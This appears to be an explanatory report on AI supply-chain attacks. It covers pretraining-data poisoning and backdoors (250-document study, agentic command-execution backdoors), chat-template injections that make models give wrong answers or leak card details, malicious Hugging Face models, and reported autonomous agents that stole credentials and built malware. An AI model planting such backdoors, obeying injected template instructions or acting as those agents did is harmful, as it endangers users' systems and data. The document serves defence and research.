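Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, so an attacker can influence it without breaking into an AI company. Earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others showed two ways to do this. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain on one of these lists controls what later users download from that domain. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set.

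Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a much broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in training data:

*P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)*

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive. In copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with their own text, then ran the copies through the tools used to build the Dolma 3 training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and filters for problems such as low quality and non-English text kept 5.5% of the remainder. Multiplying the three percentages gives an estimated share of about 0.13% of pages that could carry inserted comments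 into the training data.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to target about 190,000 random pages. But most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker can skip them. Each comment posted on the remaining pages has about a 4% chance of reaching the dataset, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

This estimate probably overstates how well the attack would work. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. On the poisoned pages, this rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Advertisements, which also put a stranger's words on many pages, didn't work because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

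### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in the largest pre-training poisoning experiments at the time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

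The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

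Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by a short made-up tag as the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it saw the tag and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is harmless, and it is easy to measure in a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

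The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

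They also poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. Across the same range of dataset sizes, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German at least 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor is not always 250. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. A model with 1.5 billion weights needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer.

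A more complicated behaviour took far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 4 billion weights to secretly upload the user's credentials once the date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data showed no consistent effect. However, the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, which makes this a weaker test than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range.

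Clean data still helped hide the backdoor, so an attacker who uses too much poisoned data makes it easier to notice. Of the 36 backdoored agents trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

### Why a fixed count is worse news

If an attack needed 0.1% of the training data, as one earlier study assumed, a poisoner would need about 155,000 documents of the same length to attack the 13-billion-weight model, and almost 9 million for a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Larger models would then be safer because their developers use more text. If the number is fixed, the attacker needs 250 documents for either dataset and has more places to put them in the larger one.

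A fixed count of poisoned documents also makes inspection harder. If the documents in the largest model's training set averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in a million was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing even one. Automated filters can check every document, but they have to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave 250, enough for the attack to work.

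Anthropic argues that publishing the result still helps defenders more than attackers. It says attackers were mainly limited by their ability to get anything into a particular dataset, and that someone who could guarantee one page was included could always make that page longer. Defenders can also inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. This is a fair argument, but it only works if developers do these inspections. It is also somewhat weaker if comment sections are as open as Graf and colleagues estimate.

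Nobody knows whether the count stays fixed for the largest models. The largest model tested in the study had 13 billion weights, and the planted behaviour was very simple.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A pre-trained model goes through post-training before anyone uses it, and Souly and colleagues didn't show that their gibberish backdoor would survive this. Their other experiments suggest it might not. More clean pre-training slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Llama's backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed.

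They also tried simulated alignment, in which they trained the model to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and on Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. However, this training targeted the exact behaviour that the attacker had planted, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns to favour the safer of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

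This time the planted behaviour was dangerous. When the agent saw the trigger, it was supposed to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

One trigger was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could already exist on the target company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant the trigger.

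The researchers also compared two kinds of poison. "Demonstrations" were fake conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, stating that the trigger calls for this command. Declarations worked much better. With the file-path trigger, the finished 4-billion-weight agent ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts after declarations but only 3.2% after demonstrations. One likely reason is that post-training replaces the model's conversational habits but doesn't correct a false "fact" it has learned. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they don't look like chat transcripts.

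Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt, and 92.7% is the share of prompts on which it ran the command at least once. A success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce that figure, so the backdoor is much less reliable than 92.7% suggests. It is still alarming in an agent that performs thousands of tasks. With the rare symbols, the share was only 10.5%.

The backdoor was more persistent in larger models. For declarations with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples on tasks without the trigger.

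Other studies found that clean training removes most of the effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned pre-training data with short texts that praised one brand over its competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the backdoor work over 90% of the time.

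| Study | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Switch to German | Answering German questions in English | Almost nothing |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Comply with harmful requests | Preference training on harmlessness | Backdoor inactive |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion weights | Prefer one brand | Chat and safety examples | 2.6 of 19.0 percentage points |
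| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Run a malicious command after a file path | All three stages | 92.7% within 32 tries |

A plausible explanation for the differences is that clean training removes a backdoor when it covers the planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* and Hu and colleagues both used preference data from the same Anthropic collection. Training on that data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model answer them. The data doesn't cover which command to run in a certain folder. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training while jailbreak backdoors mostly didn't, which fits this explanation.

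The brand experiment fits less well, because ordinary chat examples rarely compare Citroën with Renault. Its trend with model size was also the opposite of the one Hu and colleagues found, although both studies poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect after clean training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Part of the difference may come from the variety of the texts. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per experiment, whereas Hu and colleagues generated about 500,000 documents on thousands of topics. A model may learn a rule more deeply if the rule appears in many contexts, but nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the number of contexts.

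An attacker who can reach the later stages of training doesn't need a backdoor that survives them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned post-training datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. This attack requires access to a more closely guarded part of the training process, or a developer who gets post-training datasets from someone else.

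### Count, fraction and what theory explains

Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned samples and their share of the training data always changed together. Their results therefore neither contradict the 250-document study nor confirm it for agents.

Hu and colleagues' smallest dose of poison was 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. With Hu and colleagues' dose and the rare-symbol trigger, the finished 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a dose 20 times larger gave a slightly lower rate (0.8%). But it suggests that a more complicated backdoor rarely works after post-training when the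 amount of poison is only about what reliably makes a pre-trained model produce gibberish.

Theory doesn't yet explain when the count matters and when the fraction does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, sounds as if it should settle the question, but it deals with general damage and has no triggers. It asks how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction ε grows. In the researchers' own pre-training runs, the damage roughly followed

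*damage = C × εᵃ*

where C and a are constants fitted to each model and stage of training. The exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising. Normally a small amount of poison should move the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Clean training has already brought the loss to a minimum, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. The damage should therefore be proportional to ε², so that ten times less poison does a hundred times less damage.

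Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent can arise when much of the useful information is in rare, extreme examples. In their simplified model, a number q describes how rare the extreme examples are, and the exponent depends on how much data there is for each feature:

| Data per feature | Exponent a | For q = 2 | Effect of 100 times less poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few examples | q / (q + 2) | 0.5 | 10 times less damage |
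| Plenty | 2 − 2/q | 1 | 100 times less damage |

When there are only a few examples per feature, one poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones. With less poison, fewer features are affected, but each of those is still badly wrong. With plenty of data, clean examples dilute the poison across all features.

A trigger is like a feature with no clean examples, so dilution can't protect against it. This makes the fixed count easier to understand, but it is only an analogy. Halder and colleagues didn't derive it, and they caution that their link to real language models rests on assumptions they haven't established.

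Seddik and Seddik present their theory as a counterpart to the 250-document result, but it doesn't predict a fixed count either, because their formula depends on the poisoned fraction. That fraction was 22 times smaller for Souly and colleagues' largest model than for their smallest, so the formula would require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger for the largest model. In the experiments, the same trigger worked just as well on both.

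The three main works are therefore compatible, mostly because they measure different things. Souly and colleagues show that the number of poisoned documents matters for installing a simple backdoor, Hu and colleagues show that a complicated backdoor can survive post-training, and Halder and colleagues explain how general quality declines. An experiment that varied the amount of clean pre-training data while keeping the number of agent-backdoor documents fixed would connect the first two findings, but no one has done this at any of these scales.

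### Protective poisoning and persuasion

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them online, to deter AI companies from copying them. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes that people barely notice but that teach an image generator to draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when someone asks for a dog. This resembles the experiment described earlier in which a classifier learned from faint patterns in pictures that looked mislabelled to people.

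This is data poisoning by definition, because the artist chooses the examples to change the trained model. The motive doesn't affect how it works or how a developer can detect it, but it does affect who is to blame. The pictures harm only a model whose developer takes them, so they don't threaten a company that respects artists' wishes. US security agencies' advice to subtly alter a model's answers to suspected distillers works in a similar way, except that an AI company is protecting its work.

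The result about fixed counts probably doesn't carry over to a common subject like dogs. A rare trigger has no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones, but a training set may contain millions of clean dog pictures. Protective poisoning should work better for something rare, such as one artist's name or style, which is also what the artist most wants to protect.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a campaign to make such models useless and warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". Unlike an artist who protects a portfolio, someone who spreads false text across the web could also mislead people who read it and users of the models who had no say in how a company collected its data.

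Websites written to influence future models are harder to classify. Putting instructions on a page for any model that reads it today is prompt injection, while writing a page so that future models learn a claim from it is closer to poisoning, and one page can do both. But almost everyone who publishes an opinion hopes to influence readers, and a company that praises its product on its own website is only advertising, even if it knows AI companies will copy the page into their training data.

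A sensible test for poisoning is whether the text deceives people about who is speaking or how many people agree. By this test, a carmaker poisons the data if it posts thousands of comments under invented names, but not if it publishes the same claims under its own name. Developers can't easily tell the difference from the text alone, so it helps to record each document's source and to treat anonymous comments with more suspicion than the article above them.

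### Poisoning outside laboratories

InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* reviews poisoning techniques and real incidents involving deployed systems. Many systems that keep learning from their users are easy targets. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot launched in 2016, learned from conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day after users got it to post abuse. Spammers have also tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Neither case needed a hidden trigger, and the effects were visible fairly quickly.

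The evidence above on backdoors in large language models comes from experiments. Graf and colleagues simulated their comments to avoid harming real websites, and Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack. These studies show that parts of such an attack are feasible, but they can't show how often anyone tries one.

A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and most large AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for poison. Finding a backdoor in a finished model is also difficult without knowing the trigger. Attacks are hard to trace because a comment posted today may enter a dataset next year and affect an agent the year after, when the account that posted it may no longer exist.

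## Malicious model files, hubs and packages

Most developers download large models from a hub rather than train their own. They usually use Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish. A pretrained model comes with several other files and needs software to load it, and attacking those files or that software is easier than poisoning training data.

| What the developer downloads | What it is for | How it can carry an attack |
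|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output | They can contain a backdoor learned in training, or their file can run code when it opens |
| Configuration | Tells the software how to assemble the model | It can direct the software to an attacker's code |
| Python code (sometimes) | Builds designs that the standard software doesn't know | It can do anything the developer's account can do |
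| Chat template | Turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens | It can add instructions that the user never sees |
| Packages | Load and run everything else | A malicious release can steal passwords and keys |

### Weight files that run code

PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, has long saved weights in a format called pickle. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and the loading program carries them out in order. These instructions can import and call functions, including a built-in Python function that runs text as code, so loading a pickle file can run a whole program. If the weights in the file are good, the model works normally afterwards.

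Hugging Face scans each uploaded pickle file, lists the functions it imports and highlights suspicious ones. It warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof". In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, described two gaps in the scanner. The scanner compares imports with a list of dangerous functions, but researchers at another company had found functions that could run code and weren't on the list. The scanner also couldn't properly read broken pickle files, which can still be dangerous because instructions near the start run before the loader reaches the damage.

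Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file in this format has a header that describes the contents, followed by the raw numbers. Loading it can't run code, and a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in 2023, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed three AI organisations to make the format their default.

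A safetensors file is safe to open, but the model it contains may still be unsafe to use. A backdoor learned in training consists of ordinary numbers, which the format stores like any others. The format also has no effect on the configuration, template or Python code in the same repository.

### Repositories that run their own code

A new model design may need code that the standard libraries don't include, so Hugging Face lets repositories supply their own. Its libraries are supposed to run this code only if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Many companies forbid their staff to turn it on. In 2026, researchers reported several ways to bypass the setting.

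Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in transformers, the most popular library for loading language models. One field in a model's configuration could make the library fetch and run code from a second repository, even when the setting that allows this was off. The flaw existed from August 2025 until a fix in March 2026. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions, but the attack also needed an optional package that was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in that period. The smaller number better indicates how many computers were exposed, though Pluto Security is right that the exposed computers included some of the most valuable ones, such as company servers with expensive chips.

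Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, reported a different weakness in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The library checked a repository's configuration in one request and loaded the code after a second request, so someone who changed the configuration between the two could get code past the check. The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, but a brief change to a popular repository could catch some downloads by chance. Hugging Face fixed this on 1 May by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

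Datasets can carry code too, and in July 2026 an attacker used one against the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent, then collected credentials and moved through internal systems over a weekend. Mascellino attributes the intrusion to OpenAI's models. Tampering with public models could have affected far more people, but Hugging Face found no evidence of it.

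### A malicious model published by an agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a model that looked like a version of Meta's Llama, with files designed to steal credentials from any machine that loaded them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

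The agent put the same malware in custom Python code and in two pickle files. It also added a chat template that tried to break out of the template engine. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face.

Current software would have stopped parts of the attack. PyTorch has refused by default to run code from pickle files since version 2.6, and transformers processes templates in a restricted environment. But five hours later the same account published a second model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and a safer weight format would not have helped. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent.

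### Templates that add text to every conversation

For most open models, the chat template is a small program, written in the Jinja language, that runs before every reply. GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

Users often don't know who made that file. AI companies usually release full-size weights, which volunteers compress and republish as GGUF files. Someone who republishes a model can rewrite the template without changing the weights.

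Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what such a change can do. Let m be the conversation and T(m) the text that the original template produces. The altered template T′ works like this:

*T′(m) = the attacker's text + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger*

*T′(m) = T(m), otherwise*

The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Tests that don't include the trigger can't reveal it, because the model receives the same input as before. When the trigger is present, the attacker's text appears as a system instruction, which models are trained to prioritize over the user's request.

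In one experiment, the trigger was a request to answer precisely, and the text added to the template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each of 18 models 500 factual questions with the original and altered templates, both with and without the trigger. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone made little difference. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest.

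In another experiment, the template contained an instruction to include a web address of the attacker's choice. Models followed it 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when hidden in a comment and 67% when encoded. *BadTemplate* (2026) tested the same kind of attack on six open and three closed models, though an attacker would need some other way to control a closed model's template.

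Agents were also vulnerable. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the template made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's task in 68.9% of cases and Mistral-8B in 60.9%. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19.2%, but Fogel and colleagues don't count this as resistance, since the model often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning.

In a more realistic demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the whole attack can work in ordinary agent software.

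Spotlighting gave no measurable protection because it marks only text the agent reads from outside sources, while the template puts the attacker's text among the trusted instructions. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The study didn't test fixed rules on tool calls, like those in Progent. These rules apply after the model responds, so they could block a forbidden payment wherever the instruction came from.

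A developer can compare the downloaded template with the one the original company published. This takes little effort and should reveal the extra lines, but it also flags every legitimate change. Automated scanners could look for suspicious combinations, such as a test of the user's words followed by a new system instruction, though an attacker can disguise these.

In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A hub could therefore review each new template once, and an attacker's template would probably be new and so be reviewed.

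### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

The same method turned up in real attacks in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, and all five were advertised as "uncensored" or as having their refusals removed.

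An account called Mir2k published two of them, with a Windows program hidden at the end of each GGUF file. Software that loads GGUF files ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because it requires the weights to fill the file exactly.

The templates were clean at first. On 26 November, days after the uploads, Mir2k changed them to make the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted this command into Windows would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

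The other account, timdedid, published three models aimed at agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the instruction. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Düzgün's headline refers to over 2,400 victims, but the article acknowledges that this figure counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and is probably much lower. Loading the files did nothing harmful. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two Mir2k models, and anyone who downloaded these before 26 November got the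 hidden program without the command that starts it.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) cites a later count of 2,807 downloads. One of timdedid's files was still available on another hub, Ollama, where KIberblick found 173 more.

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 655,000, which sounds reassuring. But the scan could have missed several kinds of attack:

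- **Backdoors in the weights.** Malspark's tool looks at templates and hidden bytes. A model that learned its bad behaviour in training can pass both checks.
- **Disguised templates.** The scan parsed 572,184 templates without running them. An attacker who expects this can hide the trigger or spread the logic over several places.
- **Repositories that come and go.** Hugging Face had already removed the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories two days earlier. Mir2k's templates would also have looked harmless on 25 November, though a check for extra bytes would have found the hidden program.
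- **Other places.** The scan didn't cover private repositories or copies that people had already downloaded.

The Next Web (2026) reports a very different count from the security company Protect AI, which examined over four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. Most of the gap probably comes from what each count includes, since a suspicious file may be harmless. Neither count is a good estimate of how many models are malicious.

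Hugging Face's own scans are also limited. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub scans every file after each change, but KIberblick reports that the documentation limits this to files under 2 GB, which would exclude many models. Fogel and colleagues had earlier uploaded models with poisoned templates, which passed every scan. They told Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared.

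Popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety either. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and contained a script that installed malware reached Hugging Face's trending list. It had over 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the number as "likely artificially inflated".

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

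LiteLLM is a Python package that passes an application's requests to language models from different companies. In March 2026 it had about 3.4 million downloads a day. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces its compromise back to a security tool:

1. **A stolen token.** In late February, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow at Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for security flaws in software, and stole an access token.
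2. **An incomplete clean-up.** Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, so the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
3. **A malicious scanner.** On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to replace 76 of the 77 published versions of Trivy's plug-in for GitHub. The plug-in still produced normal scan results, but it also collected secrets from the machines it ran on.
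4. **Keys to publish LiteLLM.** According to Trend Micro, the Trivy compromise gave the group the keys to publish LiteLLM. Trend Micro also cites a report that an attacker hijacked the accounts of LiteLLM's maintainers. Both may be true, if the stolen secrets gave access to those accounts.
5. **Two malicious releases.** On 24 March, the attackers put version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Its malware ran when LiteLLM's proxy started. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

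The malware collected passwords and keys, including those for language-model services. A bug in it started so many processes that computers crashed, which led a researcher to discover the malware. PyPI blocked both versions after about three hours. At the usual rate, people would have downloaded LiteLLM about 425,000 times in that period, but many of those downloads would have been older versions. When Trend Micro published its account, no one had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen credentials.

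### Agent skills and invented packages

Agents also have hubs, such as ClawHub, where users of the agent OpenClaw can download "skills". A skill typically contains written instructions for a task, and sometimes programs for the agent to run. The security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. Unlike a malicious program in a skill, which is ordinary malware, malicious instructions work only if the model follows them.

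A developer can also get malware by following a coding assistant's advice. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, because they produce likely text and a likely package name isn't always a real one. An attacker can find names that a model often invents and publish malicious packages under them. People call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real names.

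Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a day about some task, and one answer in a thousand recommends the same non-existent package. If someone registers that name, the assistant will recommend their package 1,000 times a day. A developer may notice that the package is new and has no history, but an agent that installs packages by itself might not check.

### Which of these attacks are AI-specific?

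An attack is AI-specific if it would still succeed through the AI component even if the hand-written code had no bugs. This test works well for only some of these attacks.

| Attack | What makes it work | AI-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file or custom Python code | The computer runs a stranger's program | No |
| Ways around trust_remote_code | Bugs in the libraries | No |
| LiteLLM | Stolen credentials | No |
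| Poisoned chat template | Altered code adds text, and the model obeys it | Mixed |
| Malicious agent skill | A harmful program, or instructions that the model follows | Depends on the skill |
| Invented package name | The model recommends something that doesn't exist | Yes |

LiteLLM fails the test, even though it is AI software and some of the stolen keys were for AI services. The malware did not need a model to work, and a popular weather-data package could have spread it just as well. Trend Micro says that the campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure".

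An attack that uses package names invented by a model can succeed even when the package index and the installer work perfectly, because the flaw lies in what the model learned. This is an attack on the model, even though the attacker never touches it, because it exploits a predictable error in the model's output, much as an adversarial image does.

The chat template is harder to classify. Replacing part of a file that other people trust is ordinary tampering, and comparing the file with the original can reveal it. But the added text has no effect unless the model follows it, and updating the software doesn't help because the template uses only normal features of its language. The ARTEX agent's template instead tried to run code outside the template software, which would have required a flaw in that software but wouldn't have depended on a model following instructions.

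The words "free of bugs" are ambiguous here, because a poisoned template does exactly what its author intended. The attack passes the test if only mistakes count as bugs, but fails if deliberate sabotage counts too. The LiteLLM case fails either way, for the same reason as the stolen administrator password.

It also helps to apply the test to each step of an attack rather than to the whole incident. For Mir2k's models, hiding a program at the end of the file was ordinary malware distribution. Getting the model to print the command depended on the model following instructions. Getting the user to paste it was ordinary social engineering, delivered through the model's output.

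The best defence against an AI-specific threat can be an ordinary security measure. A company can block most invented packages by allowing installations only from an approved list, which many companies already do to prevent typosquatting. Comparing templates line by line takes far less work than trying to train a model to disobey some of its system instructions.

The test is therefore a poor way to divide work between an AI team and an IT team. An IT team could treat the template as harmless configuration, as Hugging Face's scanners did. An AI team could test the downloaded model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the altered template does nothing until someone uses the trigger.

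## What can be checked about a model someone else trained

A bank that downloads a model to decide on loans might ask three questions about it, and the answer to one reveals little about the others.

| Question | Tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Hashes and signatures | The publisher's own file contains a backdoor |
| Where did its data and parts come from? | An inventory of datasets and components | The inventory is wrong, or a listed dataset is poisoned |
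| Does it behave as claimed on every input? | Testing and scanning, which give only part of the answer | The model has a trigger that nobody tried |

### How model signing works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The bank can therefore compute the hash of its download and compare it with the publisher's.

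The comparison is worthless if the bank gets the hash from the same page as the file, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for each of the model's files and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with the private key.
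3. The bank's software recomputes the hashes and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a listed file.

The list can include the configuration and chat template, so this check would catch someone who left the weights alone and rewrote the template.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, maintains software that signs models of any format or size. Publishers can use their own keys, certificates or sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the standard behind it two months later.

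Some large companies use the standard. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's hub Kaggle have integrated the standard. But most developers download models from Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have published the share of downloaded models that are signed.

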